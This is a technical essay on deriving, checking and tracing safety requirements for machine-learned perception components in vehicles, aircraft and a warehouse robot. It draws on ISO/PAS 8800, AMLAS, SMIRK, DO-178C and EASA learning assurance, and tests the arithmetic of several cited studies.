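ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI safety in road vehicles, requires developers to trace data requirements to the AI safety requirements. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, works through an example in which a car must detect stop signs.

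1. Safety engineers decide how many missed stop signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles.
2. They use the number of signs the car will meet in that distance to work out the permitted probability of missing any one sign.
3. They consider how many camera frames the decision software needs to confirm a sign, and how far away the car must start braking.
4. They write three requirements on the learned component. It must detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres, limit false detections, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

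The case gives no values for the first two steps, so a reader cannot recalculate the 95%, but the distance is easier to check. A car that reacts in one second and brakes comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, can stop within 80 metres from about 43 mph. From 60 mph it would need almost 150 metres. The requirement should therefore include the highest assumed speed.

The requirement should also make clear whether the 95% applies to each sign or to the whole test set. As with the faded airport signs, a detector could reach 95% over the whole set while missing the same one sign in 20 every time. Paterson and colleagues use the same case but write "any stop sign" instead of "stop signs", which suggests that the 95% applies to each sign separately. Writing "for each stop sign" would be safer.

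### A requirement with two readings

The requirement on false detections is harder to interpret. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This can mean either of the following:

- The probability of *not* detecting a sign must be above 99%, so the component may report a false sign in fewer than 1% of frames.
- The probability of *detecting* a sign must not be above 99%, so the component may report a false sign in up to 99% of frames.

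Hawkins surely meant the stricter version, but a supplier could meet the looser one and claim to have complied. Paterson and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the probability of a false detection to be "less than 1% in each frame".

Even this wording leaves a problem. Suppose the car passes an advertising board every ten minutes and mistakes it for a stop sign for five seconds each time. The false detections fill only 0.8% of the frames, but the car may brake six times an hour for no reason. A fuller requirement might read:

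> In each listed weather and lighting condition, the component shall report a stop sign on the planned path within 80 metres in fewer than 1% of the frames that contain no such sign. It shall produce at most one run of consecutive false reports per *N* miles that is long enough to trigger braking.

The decision software determines how many frames trigger braking, and the safety engineers derive *N* from the risk of a rear-end collision.

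### Three requirements and one score

Hawkins next combines the three requirements into a single requirement that the model's mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs be at least 0.90. Lowering the minimum confidence score for accepting a detection usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as that minimum varies, and mAP is the mean of average precision over the object classes. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the labelled box enough. Testers measure the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

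Hawkins notes that the team must still show that an average precision of 0.90 satisfies the three requirements. That score doesn't guarantee them. A detector that finds 90% of the signs, never finds the rest and raises no false alarms has an average precision of exactly 0.90, but it misses twice as many signs as the 95% requirement permits.

A high overlap doesn't guarantee an accurate position either. Suppose the car estimates distance from the apparent size of a sign 75 centimetres across, which at 80 metres is about 9.4 pixels wide in the camera image. A box 1 pixel too small in both width and height has an IoU of 0.80, well above the commonly used threshold of 0.5, but it puts the sign almost 10 metres too far away.

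To validate the position requirement, Hawkins proposes showing that a box with too little overlap breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The team needs to show the reverse, that every box breaking the 1.2-metre limit has too little overlap. Otherwise a detector can pass with signs in the wrong place. It would be simpler to keep three separate pass marks and use mAP only to compare candidate models.

### Checking the datasets

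The case then sets five data requirements and checks about 52,000 images from German roads, showing 43 classes of sign, against them.

| Data requirement | What the team found or did | What an assessor could still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's camera | The camera was different, but had comparable performance and the same resolution | Was it mounted at the same height and angle? |
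| All signs are UK signs | The team removed signs that the UK does not use | Which UK signs are missing? Does it matter that German traffic drives on the right? |
| Boxes enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The team trained the labellers and checked random samples | How large an error did the checks accept? |
| Equal numbers of each UK sign | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs | Should the car respond in the same way to all the merged signs? |
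| Every viable combination of conditions | Heavy rain was scarce, so the team added synthetic images | Does synthetic rain affect the detector as real rain does? |

The last requirement is much harder to meet than it looks, because the conditions form 1,728 combinations, though some may not be viable. There are four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. If the images were spread equally over the classes, there would be only about 1,200 of each sign, which is fewer than the number of combinations.

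The team could instead require every pair of values to occur together, which leaves 183 pairs to cover per sign. This could miss dangerous combinations of three values, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. Hawkins has domain experts add such combinations to the verification data.

The levels also need definitions. In an example test that uses haze to stand in for fog, the model keeps its mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Nobody can tell whether this covers "high" fog until someone defines "high". Hawkins suggests that if the result falls short, the team could renegotiate the requirement so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog.

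To save time, the developers start from a model already trained for an autonomous truck. The data requirements also don't cover that model's training images. Those images influenced the new model too, so the team should check where they came from and what they show.

### A sentence structure for learned components

In their lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that the EARS templates are not enough for a learned component. A requirement such as "When lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output their positions" contains no error rate, number of frames or data conditions. They propose a longer structure, shown here with a requirement for the warehouse robot.

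| Part | Warehouse example |
|---|---|
| Context | In straight aisles with lighting of at least 100 lux, |
| Condition | when a person is 5.4 to 8 metres ahead, |
| Metric | the number of images in which the component reports them |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | shall be at least three |
| Number of inputs | out of eight consecutive images, |
| Probability of failure | failing in fewer than one encounter in ten million, |
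| Confidence | with 95% statistical confidence. |

Filling in every part exposes problems early. Here, the last two entries require the 30 million failure-free encounters calculated earlier, so the team can see before training begins that it needs another sensor or a different allocation. The study leaves a full treatment of confidence to later work. It uses "confidence" to mean both how often a condition must hold and uncertainty about the requirement, so a team using the structure should choose one meaning.

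### From 10⁻⁸ per hour to recall and precision

The study's car is 1.8 metres wide and drives at 31 metres per second in a lane 3.7 metres wide. A trained model finds the lane markings, a tracker estimates the car's position between them, and a controller steers.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Do not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
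| Perception | Do not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |
| Model | Mean squared position error below "0.66 m" |

The general approach makes sense. A centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves some room for imperfect steering on a straight road. The requirements also account for how long an error lasts.

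### Checking the arithmetic

A reader with a calculator can check most of the chain, and several links do not hold.

Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that failures tend to persist, so the failure probability grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame. They calculate that keeping the probability of 143 consecutive failures below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ requires an initial failure probability below 0.027, or an accuracy of 0.973. They then adopt an accuracy of 0.889, which permits four times as many errors, and explain that they balanced the result against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". That may be reasonable, since a tracker can bridge short gaps, but they give no figures to show that the mitigations and validation results justify a factor of four.

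**The growth model.** This formula reproduces the 0.027:

P¹⁴³ × 1.05^(0 + 1 + … + 142) = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The calculated probability of failure in a single frame exceeds 1 from the 76th frame and reaches about 27 by the last. If it is capped at 1, the permitted initial value becomes about 0.24, and an accuracy of 0.889 is easily enough. But this depends on the factor of 1.05, for which the paper gives no source. With a factor of 1.2, the permitted initial value falls to about 0.07, and an accuracy of 0.889 is too low.

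The limits on the car and on perception are per hour, but the probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to a run of 143 frames. In the study, 94 frames take 0.94 seconds, so the camera takes 100 frames a second and an hour contains about 2,500 such runs. At that probability per run, the total would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly 300 times the limit on perception.

To limit extrapolation, the study requires that the probability of detecting no marking in a frame be at most 0.798. This is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is correct only if the frames are independent. The study's growth formula would give a limit of about 0.08. The limit also covers frames with no markings to find, which no detector can control, so a limit on those frames belongs among the assumptions about the road.

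The study derives its recall and precision requirements from a limit of 0.027 on all errors together. A recall of 0.910 allows the model to miss markings in 9% of the frames that contain them. These misses stay within the limit only if at most 30% of frames contain markings, which would be unusual on a motorway.

The requirement limits the mean squared error to "0.66 m", but the unit is wrong because squared error is measured in square metres. If it means 0.66 square metres, the typical error can be 0.81 metres, which is above the limit on perception. Squaring that limit would give 0.44 square metres, but this would restrict only the average. A model that is 2 metres out in a tenth of frames and perfect in the rest would pass, with a mean squared error of 0.40 square metres. Shahbeigi and colleagues chose this measure because it penalises large errors, but here it doesn't prevent them. The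 requirement also allocates the whole 0.66 metres to the model, which leaves nothing for errors in the tracker.

A table in the study links every requirement to the paragraph that justifies it. The table looks complete, but the link for the accuracy requirement points to a label missing from its section. Finding the other problems requires following the links and repeating the calculations.

None of this shows the method is wrong, but other projects should not copy the study's thresholds. Shahbeigi and colleagues had limited space, concentrated on the practical difficulties and left the full derivations to a longer paper, which may resolve some of these points. They also published enough numbers for others to check their work, which makes the study more useful than one that gives only the final recall.

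### Dividing the operating domain into parts

AMLAS suggests developing performance and robustness requirements separately. Shahbeigi and colleagues instead attach each performance requirement to one or more parts of the operating domain, which they call partial operational domains. They begin with one part, such as a motorway in sunshine, then change one or more attributes to create the next, such as the same motorway in rain. They continue until the parts together cover everything relevant to the model. They record any attribute they leave out, such as air temperature.

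For the warehouse robot, the team could begin with people standing in a bright, straight aisle and then add kneeling people, dim light and blind corners. Each part would have its own pass mark.

If one part adds kneeling people and another adds dim light, the merged description lists both, even though nobody has tested the detector on someone kneeling in dim light. The team should therefore record the tested combinations as well as the merged list.

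### Specifying part of a concept

Even with precise numbers, a developer has to know what counts as a person. Nobody can write a complete definition, but *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2019) proposes writing down the parts that can be defined. For the warehouse, these might include the following.

| Kind of statement | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | A person is less than 2.5 metres tall | Flag a "person" who is 4 metres tall as an error |
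| Sufficient condition | Anything with a visible human head, trunk and legs is a person | Generate examples the model must detect |
| Invariance | Dimming the lights does not change who is there | Compare the model's answers on bright and dim versions of an image |
| Equivariance | If the image shifts 20 pixels left, each box shifts 20 pixels left | Test the positions of boxes without new labels |

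A wrong necessary condition can be dangerous. "A person's feet touch the floor" is false when a worker climbs a ladder to restock a top shelf, so software that discards every detection breaking this rule will miss that worker. It is safer to flag such detections for investigation than to delete them. Necessary conditions can also make the robot more cautious. For example, it can treat any uncertain object under 2.5 metres tall as a possible person, though it will then make more needless stops.

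Developers can turn some of these statements into automatic tests. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) presents Nomos, a language for specifying how one model's outputs on several inputs should relate to each other. A Nomos specification has a precondition on the inputs, ordinary Python code that runs the model on them, and a postcondition on the results. For the warehouse robot, the precondition could be that two images show the same scene, one of them dimmer, and the postcondition that every person reported in the bright image is also reported in the dim one. This test catches inconsistent results, but a model that misses the same person in both images still passes.

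A partial specification can also reveal gaps in a dataset. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) search domain knowledge for attributes commonly associated with "pedestrian". They turn these into statements such as "pedestrian has-a wheelchair" and use them to augment the training data. The method should find familiar variations more easily than those specific to a site, such as a worker reaching through a shelf, so the team still needs to consult the people who work in the aisles.

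### If a person can see it

A team also needs a way to decide how much rain, blur or darkness the model must tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human vision as the standard. If a change to an image doesn't affect what people recognise in it, the change shouldn't affect the model's answer either.

They measure the visible change to an image on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that people cannot see the change or that it improves the image. About 2,000 participants looked at photographs for a fifth of a second each and chose "car" or "not car". Some photographs were originals, and others had one of eight changes, such as frost, blur or lower contrast. For each kind of change, Hu and colleagues found the level at which people's performance fell significantly. They then set two requirements for changes up to such a level:

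- **Correctness preservation:** the model must be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals. For frost, this applies up to a visible change of 0.84.
- **Prediction preservation:** the model must keep its original answers at least as often as it does for barely changed images. For frost, this applies up to 0.91, and testers need no labels.

None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some of the gaps were small. Under added noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell by an estimated 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061, so the test could not rule out a somewhat larger drop. The two requirements also exposed different weaknesses. Under image compression, one model ranked second of seven for keeping its accuracy but last for keeping its answers unchanged.

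This approach could replace the undefined "high" level of fog in the stop-sign case with one based on what drivers can still recognise. Hawkins already wants that detector to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver. The thresholds would need a new experiment, though, because they depend on the images. For frost, the correctness threshold was 0.84 on one set of photographs and 0.61 on another with much lower resolution. Hu and colleagues tested only the recognition of cars in still images, not the detection of people in video.

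Correctness preservation is also relative to the model's performance on the original images. In the paper's example, a model that recognises one of three original images and a third of the changed ones meets the requirement, so the team must also set an absolute limit on misses. Human vision is too low a standard where people can't see well. If colleagues can't see a worker in dark clothes in a dim aisle, the detector can meet the requirement without detecting that worker, but the robot must still not hit them. The team would need better lighting, another sensor or a lower speed.

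### What developers still lack

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports on interviews with 19 practitioners at five companies. The practitioners had difficulty specifying requirements upfront and often relied on scenarios and descriptions of the operating domain. They also struggled to specify data and annotations and to quantify quality.

Researchers have developed some tools for these problems, several of them before the interviews. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe a labelling tool that made people's labels more consistent, and the language SEMKIS-DL, which links customers' requirements to datasets and performance measures. They found only one framework that provides a benchmark for judging whether a dataset is sufficient. This framework compares the concepts in the dataset with those in the wider domain. Such tools are not yet widely used in industry.

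Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider partial specification viable, but say it is hard to decide how much is enough. They expect runtime monitoring to help cover what the specification leaves out. They also report that robustness still has no generally accepted definition, so a contract that requires a supplier's detector to be "robust to poor lighting" should state the light levels, the groups of people, the permitted miss probability for each group, and how the buyer will test the detector.

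## Tracing requirements to data, model and tests

The warehouse team now has a hazard record, requirements at each tier, limits on the detector's errors and requirements on its data. It must be able to trace all of these to the tests. Engineers have long kept such links for hand-written software, but several of them break when training produces the function.

### What links do for written software

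DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, separates high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Developers must maintain links in both directions between the requirements at every level, the source code and the tests (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*).

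A traceability link can be as simple as a code comment. In an example from *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018), an engineer writes a requirement's number above the function that implements it. The comment doesn't show that the function is correct, but the engineer has to think of a reason for the function to be there.

Missing links are often more informative. If no code refers to a requirement, the developers have probably forgotten to implement it. Code without a matching requirement may be unnecessary or do something nobody wanted. For example, if a reviewer of the warehouse robot's planner finds a function that delays braking when the battery is low, and no requirement calls for it, someone has to justify the function or delete it.

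As a second check, developers confirm that every requirement has tests, then measure which code those tests ran. Code that the tests never reached may implement an unintended function, or a test or requirement may be missing. The strictest measure covers the individual conditions within each decision. If the planner brakes when the detector reports a person or the scanner triggers, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

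### Where the links break

A neural network runs the same code for every image, mostly multiplying and adding numbers. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly chosen input ran 100% of a network's code. A single photograph of an empty aisle could therefore achieve full code coverage for the warehouse detector without testing whether it can detect a person.

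The low-level requirements are missing too. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that if engineers could break "find the pedestrians" down into steps detailed enough to code, they could write the program by hand. Engineers use a network because nobody has managed this. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore look for the nearest equivalent of each document in a conventional project.

| Written software | Neural network | What happens to the link |
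|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | The same | It survives |
| Low-level requirements and software design | Training data, network architecture and training settings | It needs a substitute |
| Source code | Handwritten code and learned weights | Reviewers can trace the code but not the weights |
| Tests of low-level requirements | None | It disappears |
| Tests of high-level requirements | Test datasets | It survives, but nobody can expect every test to pass |

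Software can automatically link weights to the training images that influenced them most. Aravantinos and Diehl reject this approach because a reviewer who can't tell what a weight does learns nothing from knowing which images shaped it.

Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to avoid this problem for software whose failure would have little effect on safety. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The rules for low-level requirements don't apply at level D, so a project that treats the trained network as a low-level requirement doesn't have to meet them for the part that nobody can trace.

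Collins Aerospace has taken a level D network through the US regulator, the FAA. The network suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who make the decision. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA agreed on a method of showing compliance based on the network's design, training data and test results. This is a sensible way to gain experience, but it does not help with a detector whose misses can injure someone.

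### Training data as requirements

If training data determine what a network does, reviewers could examine the data as they would low-level requirements, as Banks and Ashmore (2019) propose in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*. They start from seven properties that low-level requirements should have under DO-178C, such as accuracy and traceability, and derive nine areas in which a team needs confidence in its data. For instance, the data must relate to the intent of the high-level requirements, contain no bias, agree with each other, and cover failures as well as normal operation.

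Banks and Ashmore use the example of a fictional drone that must detect when it has landed on rough ground. A network receives the airspeed, the height from a laser and two accelerations, and classifies the drone as "in air", "on approach", "landing" or "landed". The training data should include cases in which one sensor fails, such as a height reading of 100 feet while everything else indicates a landing. They consider it unreasonable to expect the network to cope with three failures at once.

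Consistency is harder to achieve. During a very smooth landing in wet conditions, the laser may read too high because of stray reflections, and the accelerometers may register almost nothing. The data is then labelled "landing" even though the readings look like flight. More examples like this won't help a network distinguish two situations that produce the same sensor readings. Resolving the contradiction in the data may require changing the drone's design by adding another sensor.

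The weakness of treating data as requirements is that data also contain patterns nobody asked for. A reviewer can strike out an unwanted sentence in a written requirement, but an unwanted pattern in data is harder to find. For example, a detector can learn to find orange vests instead of people even when every training image is correctly linked to "find people in the aisles". The pattern is in the collection as a whole, so checking the links one image at a time won't reveal it. Banks and Ashmore acknowledge that bias is hard to detect in data and point to methods that look for it in the trained model. They also warn that a tool that generates extra data from a small sample can amplify the sample's bias.

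Aravantinos and Diehl propose putting a document called a domain coverage model between the requirements and the dataset. Linking every image directly to "recognise obstacles in an urban setting" doesn't show why any particular image is in the dataset. The domain coverage model divides the setting into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and each image links to its part. The division is too coarse if too many images share a part, and too fine for the team to fill every part if hardly any do.

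For the warehouse, one part might be "kneeling, dim light, half hidden by a shelf". A reviewer could see at once that it contains four images. The model would reveal the problem with the vests only if somebody had thought to list clothing.

After a safety conference rejected their paper, Aravantinos and Diehl published it with the reviews. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The reviewer is right, because this document can justify the choice of images, but only tests can show what the network learned from them.

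### A substitute chain

A team can replace the broken links with a longer chain that runs through the data and training. This hypothetical example traces one requirement for the heavier, camera-only version of the warehouse robot.

| Link | Example | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model requirement | Miss a kneeling person 5.4 to 8 metres away in at most 3.9% of images | What the developers must achieve | Whether the limit is strict enough |
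| Data requirement | At least a quarter of the people in the training images kneel or lie down | Why the team collected these images | Whether such data produce a good enough model |
| Dataset version | Version 14, with the source of every image | Which images the developers used | Patterns that run across the images |
| Training run | Run 212, with its code, settings, random seed and starting weights | How to repeat the training | What the model learned |
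| Model version | Version 3.2, with a checksum that identifies the file | Which model came out of the run | Whether it behaves the same on the robot's computer |
| Test on a named subset | 6,000 images of kneeling people from 750 encounters | Which condition the test covers | Whether the images resemble this warehouse |
| Result | 3.0% missed | That the model met the limit on these images | How it performs on others |
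| Accepted limitation | The robot stays out of aisles darker than 150 lux | What protects people where the model is too weak | Whether the robot obeys the restriction |

The last two rows need explaining, because the miss rate of 3.0% across all 6,000 images meets the limit. The detector misses the person in 90 of the 5,000 images from aisles of 150 lux or more (1.8%), and in 90 of the 1,000 images from darker aisles (9%). The robot is supposed to work in the darker aisles too, but the average doesn't show the failure there. The team can see it only because the test records the light level of each image.

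Somebody then has to decide what to do about the dark aisles. A rule that keeps the robot out of them restricts the whole machine, so it belongs in the safe operating concept, as the slowing rule does. If the rule appears only in the test report, the robot will keep driving in light levels of 120 lux.

Aravantinos and Diehl observe that developers arrive at a network by trial and error, so the finished network shows little about why it was designed that way. They suggest tracing the engineers' decisions instead, by linking each version to the previous one and to the scores that justify the change.

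Developers could cheat by presenting their last attempt as their first. To prevent this, Aravantinos and Diehl consider requiring every project to start from an approved simple network and change it in small steps. However, some designs improve only after several additions. A supplier may also refuse to share a development history that reveals its methods.

They want a single metric for comparing versions, but for a safety requirement the history should record a separate score for each hazard.

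### SMIRK: a chain that anyone can inspect

Companies rarely publish a whole safety case, but the developers of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator, have released theirs along with the code and images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how they followed AMLAS to build the safety case. They believe this is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators.

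The car's radar tracks objects and calculates the time to collision. When this drops below four seconds, a trained detector classifies the object in the camera image as a pedestrian or not. A further check, called a safety cage, rejects inputs that look unlike the training data. If the detector finds a pedestrian and the safety cage does not reject the input, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The team started from one system requirement and two hazards, "missed pedestrian" and "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something else.

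| Level | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| System | Brake *if* a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | Brake *only if* a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Learned component | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar gives less than four seconds to collision | Reject false positives that do not resemble the training data |
| Performance | Accuracy of 93% within 80 metres; at most 7% false negatives within 50 metres; in 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed more than once | At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres |

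Two more performance requirements apply to the component. It must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position and process at least ten images a second.

From there the chain continues through the 34 items that AMLAS requires. They include the data requirements, a log of how the team generated the images, the three datasets, the model, the results on the verification data, a log of errors and the results of testing the whole system in the simulator. A table gives the location of each item. The annotated images alone take up 185 gigabytes, even though the system is designed to work only in very restricted conditions.

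The performance requirements are not equally strict. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 7% of images, and each miss is independent of the others. The probability of at most one miss in five images is

0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.957

so more than 4% of sequences fail, when the requirement allows 1%. With independent misses, the detector would have to miss no more than about 3.3% of images. If it always missed all five images of a sequence together, the limit would be 1%. An assessor therefore needs the result for sequences, since an accuracy of 93% could go with either a pass or a failure.

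### Where SMIRK's chain depends on judgement

Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted most of the other figures from an earlier study of pedestrian crossings. They also tested the 93% empirically, which can show that the threshold works in their simulator. But the chain of requirements doesn't trace the threshold back to a tolerable rate of injury.

The four-second threshold comes from the design on which the team based SMIRK, and the team checked it by calculating braking distances at different speeds. A car closing on a pedestrian at 72 kilometres an hour is 80 metres away when four seconds remain. If it closes faster, the component must identify the pedestrian from more than 80 metres away, where none of the accuracy figures apply. The link between the two levels therefore depends on a speed limit in the operating domain.

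The step from the system requirement to the component also leaves gaps that the numbering doesn't reveal:

- The component has to identify only pedestrians whom the radar has already found. A pedestrian whom the radar misses breaks the system requirement without breaking either requirement on the component, so the radar needs a requirement of its own.
- A scarecrow may resemble the training data closely enough to pass the safety cage. The limit on false positives covers this case, although the requirement above it does not.
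- The cage can't know which unfamiliar inputs are false positives. If the training images show nobody in a wheelchair, it may reject a real person, and the protection against ghost braking then causes the other hazard.

Formal inspections provide the evidence that the requirements on the model and its data are adequate. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the documents separately, met to compare their findings, and then checked the corrections. The team also used the separate findings to estimate how many problems remained undetected, using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. If one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same kind of problem, which is likely when they have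 worked on the same project.

Borg and colleagues also report that using a simulator particularly limits the value of negative examples, which are images of things other than pedestrians. A simulated country road contains only the objects somebody put there, so it may lack the bin bags, signposts and deer found on real roads. The evidence that SMIRK avoids ghost braking is therefore weaker than the evidence that it detects pedestrians, even though both have complete trace links. This weakness matters because the team judged that a driver could do almost nothing about ghost braking, but could brake for a pedestrian SMIRK had missed.

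### Putting the chain into a safety case

Trace records link each requirement to its data, model and tests, and the safety case must include an argument for why these records are enough. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to draw the argument as a diagram. Goals are claims, strategies explain how smaller goals support a larger one, and solutions are the evidence at the bottom. Contexts and assumptions sit beside the claims they limit. AMLAS supplies a GSN pattern for each of its stages, and SMIRK's safety case fills in these patterns.

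Here is a short argument for kneeling workers, written as a table instead of a diagram.

| Element | Content | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The detector fails to confirm a kneeling person in fewer than one encounter in ten million | Strategy 1 |
| Context 1 | Straight aisles of 150 lux or more, with the person 5.4 to 8 metres away | |
| Assumption 1 | The detector's misses in successive images are independent | |
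| Strategy 1 | Argue from the limit on single images | Goals 2, 3 and 4 |
| Goal 2 | Missing at most 3.9% of images is enough to achieve Goal 1 | Solution 1: the calculation and its review |
| Goal 3 | The test images represent kneeling workers in this warehouse | Solution 2: the data validation report |
| Goal 4 | Model version 3.2 misses at most 3.9% of images | Solution 3: the test result of 1.8% |

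Every goal has support, but the argument is unsound because Assumption 1 is almost certainly false, since misses tend to persist through an encounter. The diagram shows the assumption next to the main claim, where an assessor can challenge it, whereas in a spreadsheet of links it would probably be a line in the calculation behind Solution 1.

To repair the argument, the team has to replace the strategy with one based on failures counted over whole encounters. The new strategy requires far more evidence than 750 encounters can provide, so the team will probably have to weaken Goal 1 by adding the safety scanner.

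Writing an argument in GSN doesn't test whether its statements are true. A team could leave out the assumption, and the diagram would look tidier. The satisfaction arguments from the earlier tiers fit into the same structure, with the higher requirement as the goal and the reasoning as the strategy.

### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has accepted that nobody can trace a model's weights to requirements and instead asks for confidence in the learning process, which it calls learning assurance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this means planned, systematic work to show that a team has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and copes with new and disturbed inputs.

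Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with design on the way down and testing on the way up. EASA adds a second V for managing the data and for training and checking the model, which produces a W. Several of the objectives in its March 2024 guidance concern traceability:

- The developers trace the conditions the learned component must handle to the operating conditions of the whole system, where these correspond.
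- They trace each dataset back to its source data, through every intermediate version, and show that each operation is reproducible.
- They document any change between the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft, and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour.

The second objective matters most when developers clean the data. If a script deletes blurred images, it may delete most of the images of people in dim aisles. An assessor can detect this only by comparing the dataset with what the cameras recorded.

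Assessing completeness still requires judgement under this guidance. EASA suggests dividing the possible inputs into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and counting the examples in each. But it concludes that the assessment usually takes extensive expert work, because reliable information about how often the conditions occur is hard to get.

It also doesn't explain how to derive the component's operating conditions from the system's. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) identify this as a key remaining difficulty in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. They propose steps and tables for recording both sets of conditions, and tried them on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a large table of advice to pilots. The result was more detailed than earlier descriptions for the same use, but it covers only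 some of EASA's objectives. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledged that learned behaviour may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

### The standard that has not arrived

The aviation industry has been writing a common standard for learned components since 2019, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026.

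ED-324 was not published by the June date. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases should follow by the end of June 2027.

The first edition will cover only models that developers train on labelled data and then freeze. It will stop at level C, so it will exclude the functions whose failure would be most serious. According to the slides, the central difficulty is that the design the machine develops "is not directly traceable to functional needs". Aravantinos and Diehl described it similarly in 2018.

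Regulators also disagree about what a trace should establish. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA wants developers to set requirements on measurable characteristics, such as expected error, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and what the model does outside its intended conditions. EASA mainly worried that the standard would come too late for its own rules.

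The FAA has a point, because a team could document every step of the process and still deliver a detector that looks for orange vests. But measurements of the finished model depend on the process records too, because without those records nobody can tell whether the test images were also in the training data, which would make a good score mean little. For a robot, it makes sense to ask for both the records and the measurements.

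EASA's rules are not final either. It published its first proposal in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the responses to the comments were still pending and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate with no person present. Robot developers can use the W-shaped process now, but they shouldn't describe a product as compliant with ED-324.

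### Can interpretability restore the missing link?

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained network reaches its answers. If it succeeded completely, a reviewer could point to the part of the detector that finds kneeling people and check which requirement each of the other parts serves. This would restore both directions of the DO-178C trace.

Aravantinos and Diehl wrote in 2018 that it was then impossible to interpret the role of a particular neuron. That is no longer entirely true, because researchers can now identify some features inside networks and test what they do. But the aviation documents of 2025 and 2026 don't rely on such methods to replace the missing trace. The committee's 2025 slides still describe a learned model's design as something people cannot directly understand. In EASA's 2026 paper, explainability means giving people the information they need to understand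 a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs. The evidence that the system works comes, in that paper, from requirements, data and tests.

EASA wants engineers to be able to explain a model's behaviour well enough to debug and justify it. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the model's output. Where full insight isn't possible, EASA expects additional safety measures.

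If a heatmap for the warehouse detector highlights the worker's vest but not the head or legs, the team has good reason to suspect that the detector has learned to recognize vests instead of people. A heatmap that highlights the whole body is much less informative, because the detector might still depend on the vest in a darker image.

Experiments inside the network can go further. Suppose researchers find a signal that is strong whenever someone kneels. They can suppress it and check whether the detector starts to miss kneeling people while still finding standing ones. If it does, this is evidence that links the requirement to a mechanism. It does not show that the mechanism works for every kneeling person, or that the rest of the network contains nothing harmful. The reverse trace, which exposes unwanted functions in hand-written software, needs an account of the whole network.

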